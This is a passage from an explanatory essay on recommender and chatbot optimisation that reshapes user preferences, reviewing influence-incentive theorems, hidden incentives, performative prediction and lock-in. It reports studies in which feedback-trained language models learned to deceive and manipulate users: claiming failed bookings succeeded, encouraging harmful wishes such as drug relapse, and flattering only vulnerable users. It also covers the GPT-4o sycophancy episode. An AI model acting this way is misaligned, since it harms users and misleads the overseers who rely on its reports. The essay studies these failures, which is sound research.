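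A defender of real-time reward could accept this result and argue that perhaps the AI should influence Bob, since the influenced Bob gains more than the natural Bob loses if the numbers are right. But this argument assumes that 100 points from one Bob are worth as much as 100 points from the other, and Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone can establish this. Letting the natural Bob raise his objection in proportion to the number of steps at stake would not help, because the influenced Bob could then raise his own numbers in reply, and the exchange would never end.

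In another of their examples, the two selves agree. A person in her original state gives 5 points when the AI does nothing and 0 when it influences her. Once influenced, she gives 25 when it does nothing and 20 when it carries on. She prefers inaction by 5 points in both states. Over three steps, doing nothing earns 15. Influencing her twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45, which is the best available total. The AI's best policy is therefore to do something she never wants, because it turns her into someone who gives higher marks for everything. A restaurant that could make strict reviewers generous would raise its average in the same way without improving the food. Russell's phrase about people who are easier to satisfy fits this case better than Bob's, because Bob's two selves want different things.

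As in the earlier example of happiness and beauty, we can't tell from the numbers whether the change is bad. Carroll and colleagues give a second example with the same states, actions and rewards as Bob's, and therefore the same best policy under real-time reward. Diana is tired and scrolling on her sofa, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She hates the nudges when she is tired, but once she has started moving she wants the trainer to nudge her, including at times when she is tired. Many people who would protect Bob would still let the trainer nudge Diana.

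### Why a long enough horizon favours influence

Carroll and colleagues prove that Bob's case generalises. Their Theorem 1 concerns a DR-MDP with finitely many states and actions, deterministic outcomes, and exactly two reward functions. The person starts with one reward function, and a particular action in a particular state of the world permanently switches them to the other.

Write $\theta_0$ for the original cognitive state, $\theta_1$ for the influenced one and $s'$ for the state of the world just after the switch. Let $\bar{r}$ be the average real-time reward per step over an endless future. The theorem's condition is that some policy $\pi$ satisfies

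$$\bar{r}(\pi, s', \theta_1) - \max_{\pi_0} \bar{r}(\pi_0, s_0, \theta_0) > \epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is a positive number and $\pi_0$ ranges over the policies that never make the switch. In words, the system can earn more per step from the changed person than it could ever earn from the original one. When this holds, real-time reward creates an influence incentive for every sufficiently long horizon.

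The proof compares a one-time loss of reward with a recurring gain. Reaching the switch takes a fixed number of steps and sacrifices a fixed amount of reward. After the switch, the system earns on average over $\epsilon$ more reward per step than it would under any policy that leaves the person alone. Over a long enough period, the accumulated gain exceeds any fixed loss, so no policy that avoids the switch can be optimal.

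The theorem doesn't cover Bob, because he recovers as soon as the AI stops, but it would cover a version of Bob who never recovers. With that version, the AI averages 100 points per step after the switch and at best 10 without it. Compared with doing nothing, the AI scores 110 points less on the first step and 90 more on each later step, so influence comes out ahead from the third step, as before.

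The theorem leaves out discounting, which can change which policy is better. If later rewards are discounted by a factor $\gamma$ and the interaction never ends, always showing Bob conspiracy theories is worth $-100 + 100\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, and always doing nothing is worth $10/(1-\gamma)$. Influence is then better only when $\gamma$ is above 0.55, so a system with a lower $\gamma$ does better by leaving Bob alone, however long the interaction lasts. (This calculation extends the example and doesn't come from the paper.)

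The theorem's assumptions are restrictive. Real people have many possible tastes, drift back from some of them, react unpredictably and can close their accounts. More importantly, the theorem assumes that the changed person yields more reward, which is what a critic of recommender systems would most need to prove. It also describes the best possible policy, which a real training run may never find. The theorem does show that influence need not lose a system more reward than it gains. In the cases it covers, a large initial loss only delays the point at which influence produces a net gain.

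### Clickbait and the trouble with short horizons

A system that looks only one or two steps ahead has no reason to convert Bob, and several researchers have recommended short-sighted, or myopic, systems for this reason. The paper's clickbait example shows why shortening the horizon isn't a general solution.

A recommender can offer a reader either ordinary news or clickbait. A trusting reader rewards clickbait more at first, but it leaves her disillusioned with the recommendations, so her later rewards are lower. Suppose she gives 3 points for news and 5 for clickbait, but after clickbait she gives only 1 point for anything on her next visit. A system that counts only the current visit compares 5 with 3 and shows clickbait. A system that also counts the next visit compares 5 + 1 = 6 for clickbait now with 3 + 5 = 8 for news now and clickbait next time, so it shows news. If it repeats this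 calculation on every visit, it always shows news and never the clickbait it planned for next time.

The short horizon creates the influence here. Clickbait changes the reader for the worse, but the harm comes too late to enter the system's calculation. According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. Clickbait may change what the reader believes about the service more than what she likes, but the DR-MDP counts both changes.

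A longer horizon can in turn make new kinds of influence possible. Getting someone into the habit of opening an app every morning might take weeks, so a system optimised over a single visit could never be rewarded for it. A company might extend the horizon to get rid of clickbait, because the total reward then includes any later losses that clickbait causes. But the longer horizon also gives the system time to build a compulsive habit and recover any reward it gave up in doing so, and the best policy may become one that does this.

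When these effects combine, a longer horizon can either create or remove the incentive to influence people. Carroll and colleagues construct a case in which influence is impossible with a horizon of one step, suboptimal from two to five steps, optimal from six to fifteen, and suboptimal again from sixteen onwards. In a more contrived case, influence is optimal for every odd horizon and suboptimal for every even one. They expect such alternation to be very rare in practice. Even without it, a designer choosing a horizon would first have to know which kinds of influence are possible in a particular service and how quickly each one raises the optimiser's reward.

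A system's horizon isn't always obvious. In 2016, YouTube was training its recommender on the watch time of a whole session. Such a system can be formally myopic, since it picks one video at a time without planning ahead. But how long a session lasts after a given video depends on what the system recommends next. Carroll and colleagues argue that if the company repeatedly deploys the model, collects new sessions and retrains, the process should approach the policy that reinforcement learning would have found by optimising the whole session.

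### Incentives that a change in training can reveal

In an earlier experiment, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) had produced far-sighted behaviour from short-sighted learners. Their paper, *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied algorithms that change the data they later receive. A recommender judged on how well it predicts clicks can improve its score by predicting better or by making its audience easier to predict. It might change what individual users like, or which users stay.

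Krueger and his co-authors distinguish having an incentive from acting on it. An incentive is present when a behaviour would improve performance. It is hidden when a learner would not pick up that behaviour even with unlimited training, for example because it never observes the delayed benefit. Engineers often unknowingly rely on incentives staying hidden.

To test this, the researchers built a simple game in which an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. At each step it cooperates or defects. Cooperating always lowers the current reward by half a point and raises the next step's reward by a full point. The researchers set $\gamma$ to 0 so that only the current reward counted. Under that setting, an agent should always defect, and agents with ordinary training almost always did.

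They then added population-based training, a common way of tuning learning algorithms. It runs many agents at once and regularly replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best-performing fifth. With large populations, the agents often ended up cooperating. Each agent still learned only from its present reward. But an agent that happened to have been cooperating was benefiting from its earlier moves when the procedure compared performance, so the procedure copied it. This is nearly pure selection, since no part of the system looked ahead.

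Even without a population, setting $\gamma$ to 0 did not reliably make the agent myopic. In three of five runs, Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action from experience, kept cooperating about 80% to 90% of the time. The agent mostly repeated its last action, so when it cooperated, it had usually cooperated just before, and that earlier cooperation raised its current reward. Its value estimates therefore counted the benefit of the previous action towards the present one.

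The same study included a toy news service. Whenever the recommender put an article at the top, the user's interest in that topic increased, and users who liked the top article became more likely to return. Population-based training made the predictions accurate sooner. It also made users' interests drift sooner and further, and the audience usually shrank to a single type of user after a few hundred steps. At equal accuracy, the systems with population-based training changed their users more than the other systems did when accuracy was above 60%, and less when it was below.

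Some drift was inevitable in this simulation because the researchers had written it into the rules. They varied the training method, and the amount of drift varied with it while the performance measure stayed the same. An engineer who audits only the objective could therefore miss a change in what the system does to its users. The researchers also tried moving the learners between copies of the environment, so that none could benefit from its own earlier influence. This worked well in the simple tests but failed in the news service.

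Krueger and his co-authors add that removing a system's incentive to change preferences is different from rewarding it for keeping them fixed. People change their minds in response to good arguments and new evidence, and a system rewarded for keeping their preferences fixed would have a reason to prevent that.

Kasirzadeh and Evans named the problem in recommenders "user tampering". In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021), they used causal diagrams to trace how a system's recommendations can affect its reward through the user's preferences. They also trained a standard Q-learning algorithm on a simple simulated media service, and it learned a policy that exploited its effect on the simulated users' content preferences. They argue that remedies for similar kinds of tampering don't work for recommenders, because recommenders have to affect users to do their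 job.

Both studies show that ordinary learning methods can learn to influence users when doing so is possible and rewarded. The simulated users changed according to rules the researchers set, so neither study measures how easily real people's tastes change or how much a company would gain from changing them. In 2024, Carroll and colleagues still considered it an open question whether commercial recommenders had discovered harmful strategies whose rewards take a long time to arrive.

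### Chatbots that learn from thumbs-up

A recommender can only choose among existing items, but a chatbot writes each answer for the person who asked. When developers train a chatbot on users' ratings, the person who judges the answer is also the person it was written to affect. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what such training would produce.

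The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that had already been through safety training and behaved well in nearly all of their tests. It talked to simulated users, played by other language models, and its answers were rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, also by language models. A training method called Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) then made the model more likely to give answers like the approved ones and less likely to give answers like the rejected ones. The updated model talked to the users again, and the process repeated until approval stopped rising.

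| Setting | What tended to raise approval | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Support for a harmful wish, such as returning to drugs | Encourage the wish |
| Booking, where the booking tool fails | Not hearing about the error | Claim success, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice about trying something harmful for the first time | A pleasant experience after going ahead | Leave out the risks and nudge the user towards it |
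| Political questions | Agreement with the user's opinion | Agree strongly, even with extreme opinions |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. Only the advice setting resembles Bob's case, because its users are undecided, the model's answer affects what they do, and their experience then affects how they rate the rest of the conversation. Williams and colleagues call that set-up unrealistic. In the other three settings, the model mostly exploited preferences and blind spots that users had from the start, such as a wish to hear that drugs are fine. Most of the study is therefore about winning approval by harmful means rather than changing what people want.

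In the therapy setting, the researchers also simulated a mix of users. A "gameable" minority rewarded the model for encouraging their harmful wishes, while the majority preferred sound advice. The background information implied that gameable users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot and that the others were independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage their harmful wishes and to give everyone else appropriate advice. The result also held when the backgrounds didn't describe anyone as gullible.

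A model trained for approval can win more of it by treating users differently. If 98 users want sound advice and two want encouragement, giving everyone sound advice pleases 98 and giving everyone encouragement pleases two, but a model that can tell the groups apart can please all 100. Training produces this behaviour as long as the model can detect some difference between the groups, and a company might call the result personalisation.

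Targeting of this kind is hard to detect. The models' scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity often barely changed after training, and when only 2% of users were gameable, the scores didn't differ from the original model's. The researchers tried mixing in safety data, up to three quarters of the total, which improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations. They also used another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This helped in some settings, but in the booking setting the model went from lying about failed bookings to discouraging people from travelling, for instance by asking about the weather at their destination.

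The study provides limited evidence about whether the model was planning. When Williams and colleagues had a trained model write out its reasoning before it answered, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, and it quite often described manipulating the user for that purpose. They acknowledge that this written reasoning may not reflect the computation that produces an answer. Selection can explain the results without planning, because KTO only raises the probability of answers that earned approval. The conversations in the main experiments lasted one or two exchanges. In exploratory runs with up to ten steps, training was unstable and harmful behaviour didn't increase significantly. The study therefore provides little evidence about Theorem 1, which concerns long horizons.

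The evidence is limited because the users were simulated. The researchers decided what these users would reward, and a language model playing a gullible patient may approve of bad advice far more consistently than a gullible person would. Real people may rarely press either rating button. The simulation also ended before users could arrive at the airport, find that their booking didn't exist, and complain. The 2% figure is an assumption that the researchers varied, not an estimate of how many people are vulnerable. The experiments support the claim that this kind of training can find users who reward harmful answers if something in the conversation distinguishes them. A service with millions of users plausibly has at least some such people, but we don't know how common they are or how strong the signal from their ratings would be among all the others.

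Williams and colleagues didn't repeat the work with real users because it would have been very costly and might have been unethical. They found similar behaviour in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, so the result isn't limited to Llama. They also cite a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues, in which RLHF led models to mislead real human evaluators into giving wrong feedback on factual and coding questions. That is direct evidence that training on human approval can reward deception, though it concerns the correctness of answers, not people's desires. Users are probably easier to exploit than paid evaluators, because a model may have a lot of information about a user after an hour of conversation but usually has none about the evaluator who will read its answer.

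### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had to withdraw a version of its chatbot that had a milder form of the same problem. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the updated model as flattering users, validating their doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

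The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial in separate tests. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift because it can favour agreeable answers. In some cases ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations made the effect worse, though OpenAI had no evidence that this was widespread.

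Adding a new signal can make training favour flattery even though the primary signal still penalises it as much as before. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a flattering answer scores 1 point less than an honest one on the primary signal and 3 points more on users' ratings. If ratings have a weight of 0.2, the flattering answer scores 0.4 points less overall. At a weight of 0.4, it scores 0.2 points more, and training starts to favour it.

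OpenAI's checks before the launch didn't prevent it. The model did well on the automated tests, but none of those used to approve launches measured sycophancy. A small share of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the users' response and went ahead. That response was nearly the same kind of evidence as the new training signal. A model that has learned from users' ratings to flatter them will also do well in a trial that measures their approval.

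This episode involved real users, unlike the simulations, but it is weaker evidence about causes. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and it released the changes together, so outsiders can't tell how much the rating signal contributed. The update was live for only a few days, and OpenAI published nothing on whether users' preferences changed. Flattery may have satisfied a taste for agreement that people already had. The episode therefore supports the worry that approval is a poor proxy for usefulness much more than it supports Russell's claim that optimisers make people easier to satisfy.

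In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter post from the same week, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would instead give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. This is the remedy from the clickbait example, and it should work for users who enjoy flattery today but tire of it within a month. It could backfire with users who come to expect flattery. They would still report high satisfaction after a month, and training on their reports would give the model a stronger incentive to flatter the next person from the start.

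## What happens to preferences when the loop runs many times?

One evening's feed can shift a viewer's taste only slightly. Whether hundreds of evenings add up to a large change depends on how the feed responds to her taste, how her taste responds to the feed, and whether anything pulls it back towards where it started.

### A toy model of taste drift

A toy model, made up for illustration, shows how these three things interact. Let $x_t$ be the strength of drama a viewer enjoys in month $t$, and let $c_t$ be the strength of drama in the clips her feed shows that month. Her original taste is $x_0 = 1$. Each month her taste becomes a mixture of her original taste and what she has just watched, and the feed sets its content at $k$ times her current taste:

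$$x_{t+1} = 0.6\,x_0 + 0.4\,c_t, \qquad c_t = k\,x_t$$

The feed matches her taste exactly when $k = 1$, and always shows clips 50% stronger than she currently likes when $k = 1.5$. Ranking by watch time will push $k$ above 1 if slightly stronger clips hold attention longer.

| $k$ | Taste in the first four months | Long run |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1, 0.8, 0.76, 0.752 | Settles at 0.75 |
| 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | No drift |
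| 1.5 | 1, 1.2, 1.32, 1.392 | Settles at 1.5 |
| 2.4 | 1, 1.56, 2.10, 2.61 | Settles at 15 |
| 2.5 | 1, 1.6, 2.2, 2.8 | Grows without limit |

Below $k = 2.5$, her taste settles at $0.6/(1 - 0.4k)$. At 2.5, each month's taste carries over in full to the next month and her original taste adds another 0.6, so the growth never stops. The last two rows look nearly alike after four months, although only one has a ceiling. A short study could measure the early drift accurately and still not show whether her taste would level off.

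The system can predict her taste perfectly at every step in every row. Prediction error is the difference between the prediction and her current taste, while preference drift is the difference between her current taste and her taste at the start. An engineer who checks only prediction error will therefore see zero whether or not her taste has drifted. Monthly comparisons don't help for long either, because at $k = 1.5$ the monthly change shrinks towards zero while her taste stays 50% above its original level.

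The model's most questionable assumption is that her original taste always pulls her back. Suppose instead that her taste is a mixture of last month's taste and what she watched, so that $x_{t+1} = 0.6\,x_t + 0.4\,c_t$. At $k = 1.5$, her taste again moves from 1 to 1.2 in the first step, but it then rises to 1.44 and 1.73 and keeps growing without limit, as it now does for any $k$ above 1. So the same feed can cause bounded or unbounded change, depending on whether the person has some lasting taste to return to.

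### When retraining settles

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies this kind of loop for predictive models in general. A prediction is performative if acting on it changes the outcome. For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Their main device is a distribution map, $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$. For a model with parameters $\theta$, it gives the distribution of data that people would produce if someone deployed that model. The developers then retrain on those data, choosing the model with the lowest expected loss $\ell$:

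$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_t)}\,\ell(z;\theta)$$

A model is performatively stable if retraining returns the same model. Its predictions then fit the behaviour that they themselves produce.

Retraining reaches such a point if people don't react too strongly. The map is $\varepsilon$-sensitive if a change in the model moves the data by at most $\varepsilon$ times the size of that change. (The distance between two distributions is the earth mover's distance, roughly the least work needed to reshape one pile of probability into the other.) Two further numbers describe the loss. The number $\beta$ limits how fast the loss's slope can change as the model or the data change, and $\gamma$, unrelated to the earlier discount factor, is the least curvature the loss has around its minimum. Perdomo and colleagues prove that if

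$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

then retraining converges to a single stable point from any start. Each round multiplies the remaining distance by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$, so a ratio of one half at least halves it.

If any one part of the condition is dropped, there are cases where retraining never settles. The simplest failure occurs when people react abruptly to a prediction. Suppose all drivers obey a traffic forecast. If it puts the chance of a jam at one half or more, they stay away and no jam forms. If it puts the chance lower, they all set out and cause one. Retraining then alternates between putting the chance of a jam at 100% and at zero. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that most earlier work relied on the sensitivity condition, and that the process can quickly become unstable when the distribution map isn't continuous.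 *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) extends the framework to decision-makers who see outcomes only for the cases they select. For example, a lender sees repayment only on the loans it grants, and a recommender sees clicks only on the items it displays.

A stable model need not be the best one. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a biased coin, recast here as clicks. Suppose a service forecasts that people in one group will click with probability $0.5 + \theta$, and their true probability is $0.7 + 0.2\theta$ because the forecast affects what the service shows them. The probabilities for the other group are mirrored. If the service starts by forecasting 50%, the true probability is 70%. It retrains and forecasts 70%, which raises the true probability to 74%. The next round raises it to 74.8%, and further rounds bring it closer to 75%, where forecast and behaviour agree.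 At that point, the average squared error is 0.1875.

A forecast of about 83% does better. The true figure is then about 77%, so the forecast is too high, but the average squared error falls to 0.1833 because behaviour further from 50% is easier to predict, and this gain outweighs the bias. "Best" in this theory therefore means lowest prediction error after people have reacted, and in this example the best model moves people further from 70% than the stable one does. Perdomo and colleagues also prove that the distance between the two kinds of model is at most $2L_z\varepsilon/\gamma$, where $L_z$ limits how fast the loss changes with the data, so the two are nearly the same when people barely react.

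These results describe a population with no memory, in which deploying the same model twice must produce the same data, however long people have lived with it. A population can also look stable while its members change, for example if one viewer starts watching feuds just as another stops. *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another* (Dean, Dong and colleagues, 2024) argues for models in which the system's output changes each user's internal state, and the user's resulting behaviour changes the system in turn.

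One of their examples is boredom. A viewer's attention halves at each step, and the quality of the video she sees replenishes it, so $x_{t+1} = 0.5\,x_t + q_t$. Her watch time is quality multiplied by attention. For illustration, suppose quality is steady at 1, so attention and watch time both settle at 2. If the service cuts quality to 0.5, watch time drops immediately to 1, then keeps falling, through 0.75 and 0.625, before levelling off near 0.5. A company that tested the cut on a single visit would see only two thirds of the eventual drop.

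### What the proofs of runaway taste assume

In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2019), Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues looked for conditions under which a user's interest in an item moves arbitrarily far from where it began. They call the interest weakly degenerate if it keeps reaching new extremes, even if it returns in between, and strongly degenerate if it goes to an extreme and never comes back. Their simplest case is a linear rule with the same form as the toy model. Interest converges if the multiplier on current interest is below 1 and diverges if it is above 1.

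Jiang and colleagues' first theorem concerns an item that the system shows infinitely often. If interest in the item always has some chance of rising when it is above a certain level, and some chance of falling when it is below that level, then, given a technical continuity condition, it is weakly degenerate with probability 1. They call these conditions mild, but weak degeneracy is also a weak conclusion. Even someone whose taste always drifts back to its starting point meets the definition if they are open to random shocks of any size, because over infinite time some shock will exceed any given size.

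Strong degeneracy is closer to what people fear from a feed, but it requires stronger assumptions. Interest must change by a limited amount at each step. Once it is high enough, it must rise on average by more than some fixed amount, and once it is low enough, it must fall on average by more than that amount. This comes close to assuming the conclusion, because people who already love something a great deal must reliably love it more each time they see it, which rules out viewers who get bored.

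Jiang and colleagues simulated a recommender that showed one user five of 100 items at each of 5,000 steps. Each response slightly changed the user's interest in the item. For about half of the items, a click raised her interest and a pass lowered it, and for the rest the reverse held. Unless the recommendations were random, the items she saw and the items she liked most soon narrowed to the five whose appeal grew fastest with exposure.

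A recommender that knew the user's interests exactly changed them faster than two standard algorithms that had to learn from clicks. Perfect accuracy, which failed to reveal drift in the toy model, sped it up here because the recommender wasted no time on items the user would ignore. A recommender that chose items by how quickly their appeal would grow changed interests fastest. It also collected the most clicks in the long run, which makes it a simple case of an influence incentive. Adding a little random noise to the perfectly informed recommender sped up the change by helping it find the most reinforcing items, but larger amounts slowed the change down.

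If the catalogue is fixed and the user never leaves, some item must appear infinitely often, so Jiang and colleagues recommend a catalogue that grows at least in proportion to time, along with continual random exploration. Growth alone wasn't enough in their simulations, where the two recommenders with perfect knowledge drove interests to extremes at every growth rate because they kept choosing the same items.

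Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021), in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, object that this theory treats items as unrelated, so that a user's reaction to one horror film doesn't help predict their reaction to another. Recommenders work because reactions to similar items are related. In their model, the user and each item have a list of numbers, such as how much the user likes violence and how violent the film is. The system multiplies the matching numbers, adds up the results to get a score, and converts the score into a predicted probability that the user will like the item.

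They assume that the user's real probability is always a little higher than the prediction for items with a positive score, and a little lower for items with a negative one. The difference is largest at moderate scores and fades for items that she already loves or hates. With their formula and a middling sensitivity, the system might predict a 62% chance that she will like a clip when the true chance is 79%. If it corrected its score fully, it would predict 79%, but by then the true chance would be 85%. (In the paper the system corrects itself in smaller steps.)

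Kalimeris and colleagues prove that if the items vary in every dimension of taste, this process has only one resting point, at which the user has no preferences. From any other starting point, the overall strength of the preferences the system attributes to her increases at every step. If the item features are also uncorrelated and equally scaled, every non-zero score moves further from zero and keeps its sign. The increases could still get smaller over time, and Kalimeris and colleagues leave the rate as an open question.

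Their result depends on how they define drift. Because the user always differs from the system's current prediction in the direction of her existing taste, the system can never catch up with her. If her taste had moved in response to what she watched and then stopped, the system could have learned her new taste and stopped changing. *Dynamic Causal Collaborative Filtering* (2022) criticises Jiang and colleagues' theory for treating users and items as independent, and Kalimeris and colleagues' theory for covering only one type of recommender and leaving out causality.

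Kalimeris and colleagues also ran a three-week experiment on Facebook's video recommender. They identified users for whom borderline nudity made up more than a quarter of recommended videos over a week. For about 37,000 of these users, they multiplied the scores of such videos by 0.1, and they left the scores unchanged for a control group of the same size. The treated users saw less of this material, and their likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2%. This suggests that the feed had been showing them more borderline content than they wanted. The experiment didn't measure whether their taste for it had grown, so the result isn't evidence that it had. If their taste had grown to match the feed, the rise in engagement would be harder to explain.

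Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, represent a taste $p$ and an item $q$ as directions, each a vector of length 1. The product $p^\top q$ is positive if the user likes the item and negative if she dislikes it. After each viewing, her taste becomes

$$\tilde{p}_{t+1} = p_t + \eta\,(p_t^\top q_t)\,q_t$$

which they rescale to length 1. Here $\eta$ determines how impressionable she is. She moves towards what she likes and away from what she dislikes, a pattern they call biased assimilation.

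They prove that if the system shows the same item forever, her taste converges to that item if she liked it at all, and to its exact opposite if she disliked it at all. Each viewing divides the tangent of the angle between her taste and the item by $1 + \eta$. Suppose she starts at 80 degrees from feud clips, a slight liking, with $\eta = 0.2$. After ten clips she is at about 42 degrees, and after twenty, about 8. Someone who started at 100 degrees, a slight dislike, would move just as fast towards hating them.

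High ratings are therefore very easy to get in this model. The system only needs to find one item that the user mildly likes and keep recommending it. Its total loss in ratings compared with a perfect system then stays below a constant, however long the process lasts. Her eventual enthusiasm is weak evidence that the service found what suited her, so Dean and Morgenstern consider a different goal, which is to keep her taste close to where it began. Given her initial taste and a varied enough catalogue, they construct a mix of recommendations that keeps her taste roughly unchanged, with a shortfall that grows only logarithmically with time.

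They point out that boredom would work in the opposite direction, as a negative feedback loop, but they leave it out of their model. Their update rule also starts from current taste, like the second version of the toy model, so nothing pulls the user back to her original taste. The same is true of Kalimeris and colleagues' model. In Jiang and colleagues' theory, strong degeneracy cannot occur if there is such a pull and it grows as the user moves further from her original taste. All three results therefore apply to people who reinforce their own tastes and have no lasting pull back to their original ones, but none is evidence that real people are like this.

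Other simulations find more mixed effects. *The Effect of People Recommenders on Echo Chambers and Polarization* (2021) studied systems that suggest whom to connect with. When the simulated network wasn't very segregated, recommendations made it more so. When it had already split into communities, some of the algorithms mixed them together again, although one that favoured people with similar opinions always increased the separation. In *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems*, Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West try to reconcile two findings. Automated accounts that blindly follow recommendations reach increasingly extreme content, but records of real users suggest that most people who see such content reach it in other ways. Their simulation suggests that how much users value the content could explain the difference. If most people don't value extreme videos, they pass them over,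 and the recommender can learn to show fewer.

### The lock-in hypothesis

With a chatbot, the loop can span a whole population, because one model learns from millions of people and then talks to all of them. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) argues that this could eventually make a population converge on false beliefs that contrary evidence can hardly change.

The mathematical model has $N$ agents, one AI and $N-1$ people, all estimating the same unknown quantity. At each step, every agent takes a new measurement with independent random error. Each agent keeps a private estimate, which is the average of its own measurements, and a combined belief, which also takes in what others report. The people report their combined beliefs only to the AI, which reports its own combined belief back to them.

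Agents weight each belief by its precision, which increases with the evidence behind it. The AI multiplies the precision each person reports by its trust in people, $\lambda_1$, and each person multiplies the precision the AI reports by their trust in the AI, $\lambda_2$. When trust is 1, agents accept the reported precision unchanged, and when it is 0, they ignore the report.

The error is double counting. Suppose a woman measures the quantity and reports her belief. The AI adds it to its own and reports the result, which she treats as independent support, although part of it is her own measurement. She becomes more confident and reports again, and the AI treats her added confidence as new evidence. Everyone else is doing the same. On each round trip from the people to the AI and back, the old evidence returns multiplied by $(N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2$, which gives the threshold

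$$(N-1)\,\lambda_1\lambda_2 = 1$$

Below 1, echoes of old evidence fade and new measurements eventually outweigh them. Above 1, the weight of old evidence grows exponentially while each new measurement adds only a fixed amount, so the earliest errors dominate permanently. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group then has zero probability of converging to the truth. At exactly 1, the group still converges to the truth, but in their simulations it becomes overconfident along the way.

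With $N = 101$, there are 100 people, and the group crosses the threshold once $\lambda_1\lambda_2$ exceeds 0.01. This happens if people and AI each count the other's reports at a little over a tenth of face value. At a trust of 0.12 on both sides, the multiplier is 1.44, and after ten round trips the group is counting its first evidence about 38 times over. At 0.08, the multiplier is 0.64, and the group counts the evidence less than three times over all round trips combined.

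As printed, the theorem refers to the private estimate. Qiu and colleagues can't mean that, because an average of more and more independent measurements converges to the truth regardless of whom anyone trusts. The argument works for the combined belief, which is also what their simulations track.

The result is weaker than it sounds in one respect, because a belief counts as false if it differs from the truth at all. When 100 people make independent errors, the errors in their first few measurements average out fairly well, so the locked-in belief would usually be wrong by only a fraction of one person's typical error. The theorem mainly shows that the group stops learning. This would do the most damage if people shared the same early error, for example from reading the same mistaken source, because averaging wouldn't remove it.

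The low threshold also depends on trust staying the same as the group grows. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people usually trust each member of a larger group less, and that a poll of five million may sway a reader less than a talk with five friends. If the AI gave each of the $N-1$ people a weight of $1/(N-1)$, the threshold would be $\lambda_2 = 1$ for any number of people, so the population would lock in only if people trusted the AI's reported confidence more than their own. Lock-in can still happen with a personalised chatbot that has one user, but it requires $\lambda_1\lambda_2 > 1$, which is harder to reach.

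A person who knew the AI had learned from her could also give less weight to its agreement with her, and the AI could learn from experiments or other information that doesn't come through its users. Qiu and colleagues mention fact-checking and independent AI capabilities as forces against lock-in but leave open how these forces would interact with the loop.

### Simulated believers and real chat logs

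Qiu and colleagues simulated the process in ordinary language by having a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, play 100 agents and an authority they consulted. The agents' opinions came from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue with them. The four topics included whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round, the authority read all the agents' opinions and broadcast a summary. The agents then revised their views, trusting the authority as much as the researchers had told them to. Another model placed each opinion on a scale from 0 to 1.

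On all four topics, the agents' opinions converged near one end of the scale, at around 0.1 or 0.9. One topic was whether history will judge the US Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg a failure for not retiring. The agents began in two camps, with an average opinion near 0.5, and after 200 rounds they were clustered tightly around 0.9. Some agents reversed their opinion, and others began to hedge.

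We would expect the agents to converge, because they had to consult an authority they took for an expert and never received new evidence. It is more surprising that they converged near an extreme, since simple averaging would have brought them towards the middle. This may reflect how this particular language model summarises and defers, as the amount of hedging varied with the model the researchers used.

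Qiu and colleagues' evidence from real users comes from WildChat, a collection of about 838,000 conversations that 167,062 users had with ChatGPT models through one site over a year. They removed nearly 98,000 conversations that looked like automated use. They extracted the concepts from the rest, arranged them in a tree from general to specific, and measured diversity by how far apart in the tree two randomly chosen concepts tend to be. They focused on the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

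One hypothesis was that the diversity of what users wrote would fall over time. For these value-laden concepts, diversity fell among GPT-4 users but rose among users of the cheaper GPT-3.5-turbo, and the rise was statistically significant. Across all concepts, diversity among GPT-3.5-turbo users fell in the full data but rose once the researchers removed suspected automated use. They suggest that people may have been finding more varied uses for the models. They also considered whether users had moved specialised work from one model to the other, but doubted that this could explain the difference on value-laden topics.

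The other hypothesis was that the trend in diversity would bend downwards when the site switched to a newer version of a model, trained on newer human data. Slow changes in who uses the site are less likely to explain a sudden bend on that date. On the main measure, the trend bent downwards at all three switches that could be tested. On other measures, the result for the last GPT-3.5-turbo switch was weak, and on one it pointed upwards. Among the heaviest users, after allowing for differences between individuals, diversity was lower after version switches on all six measures, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

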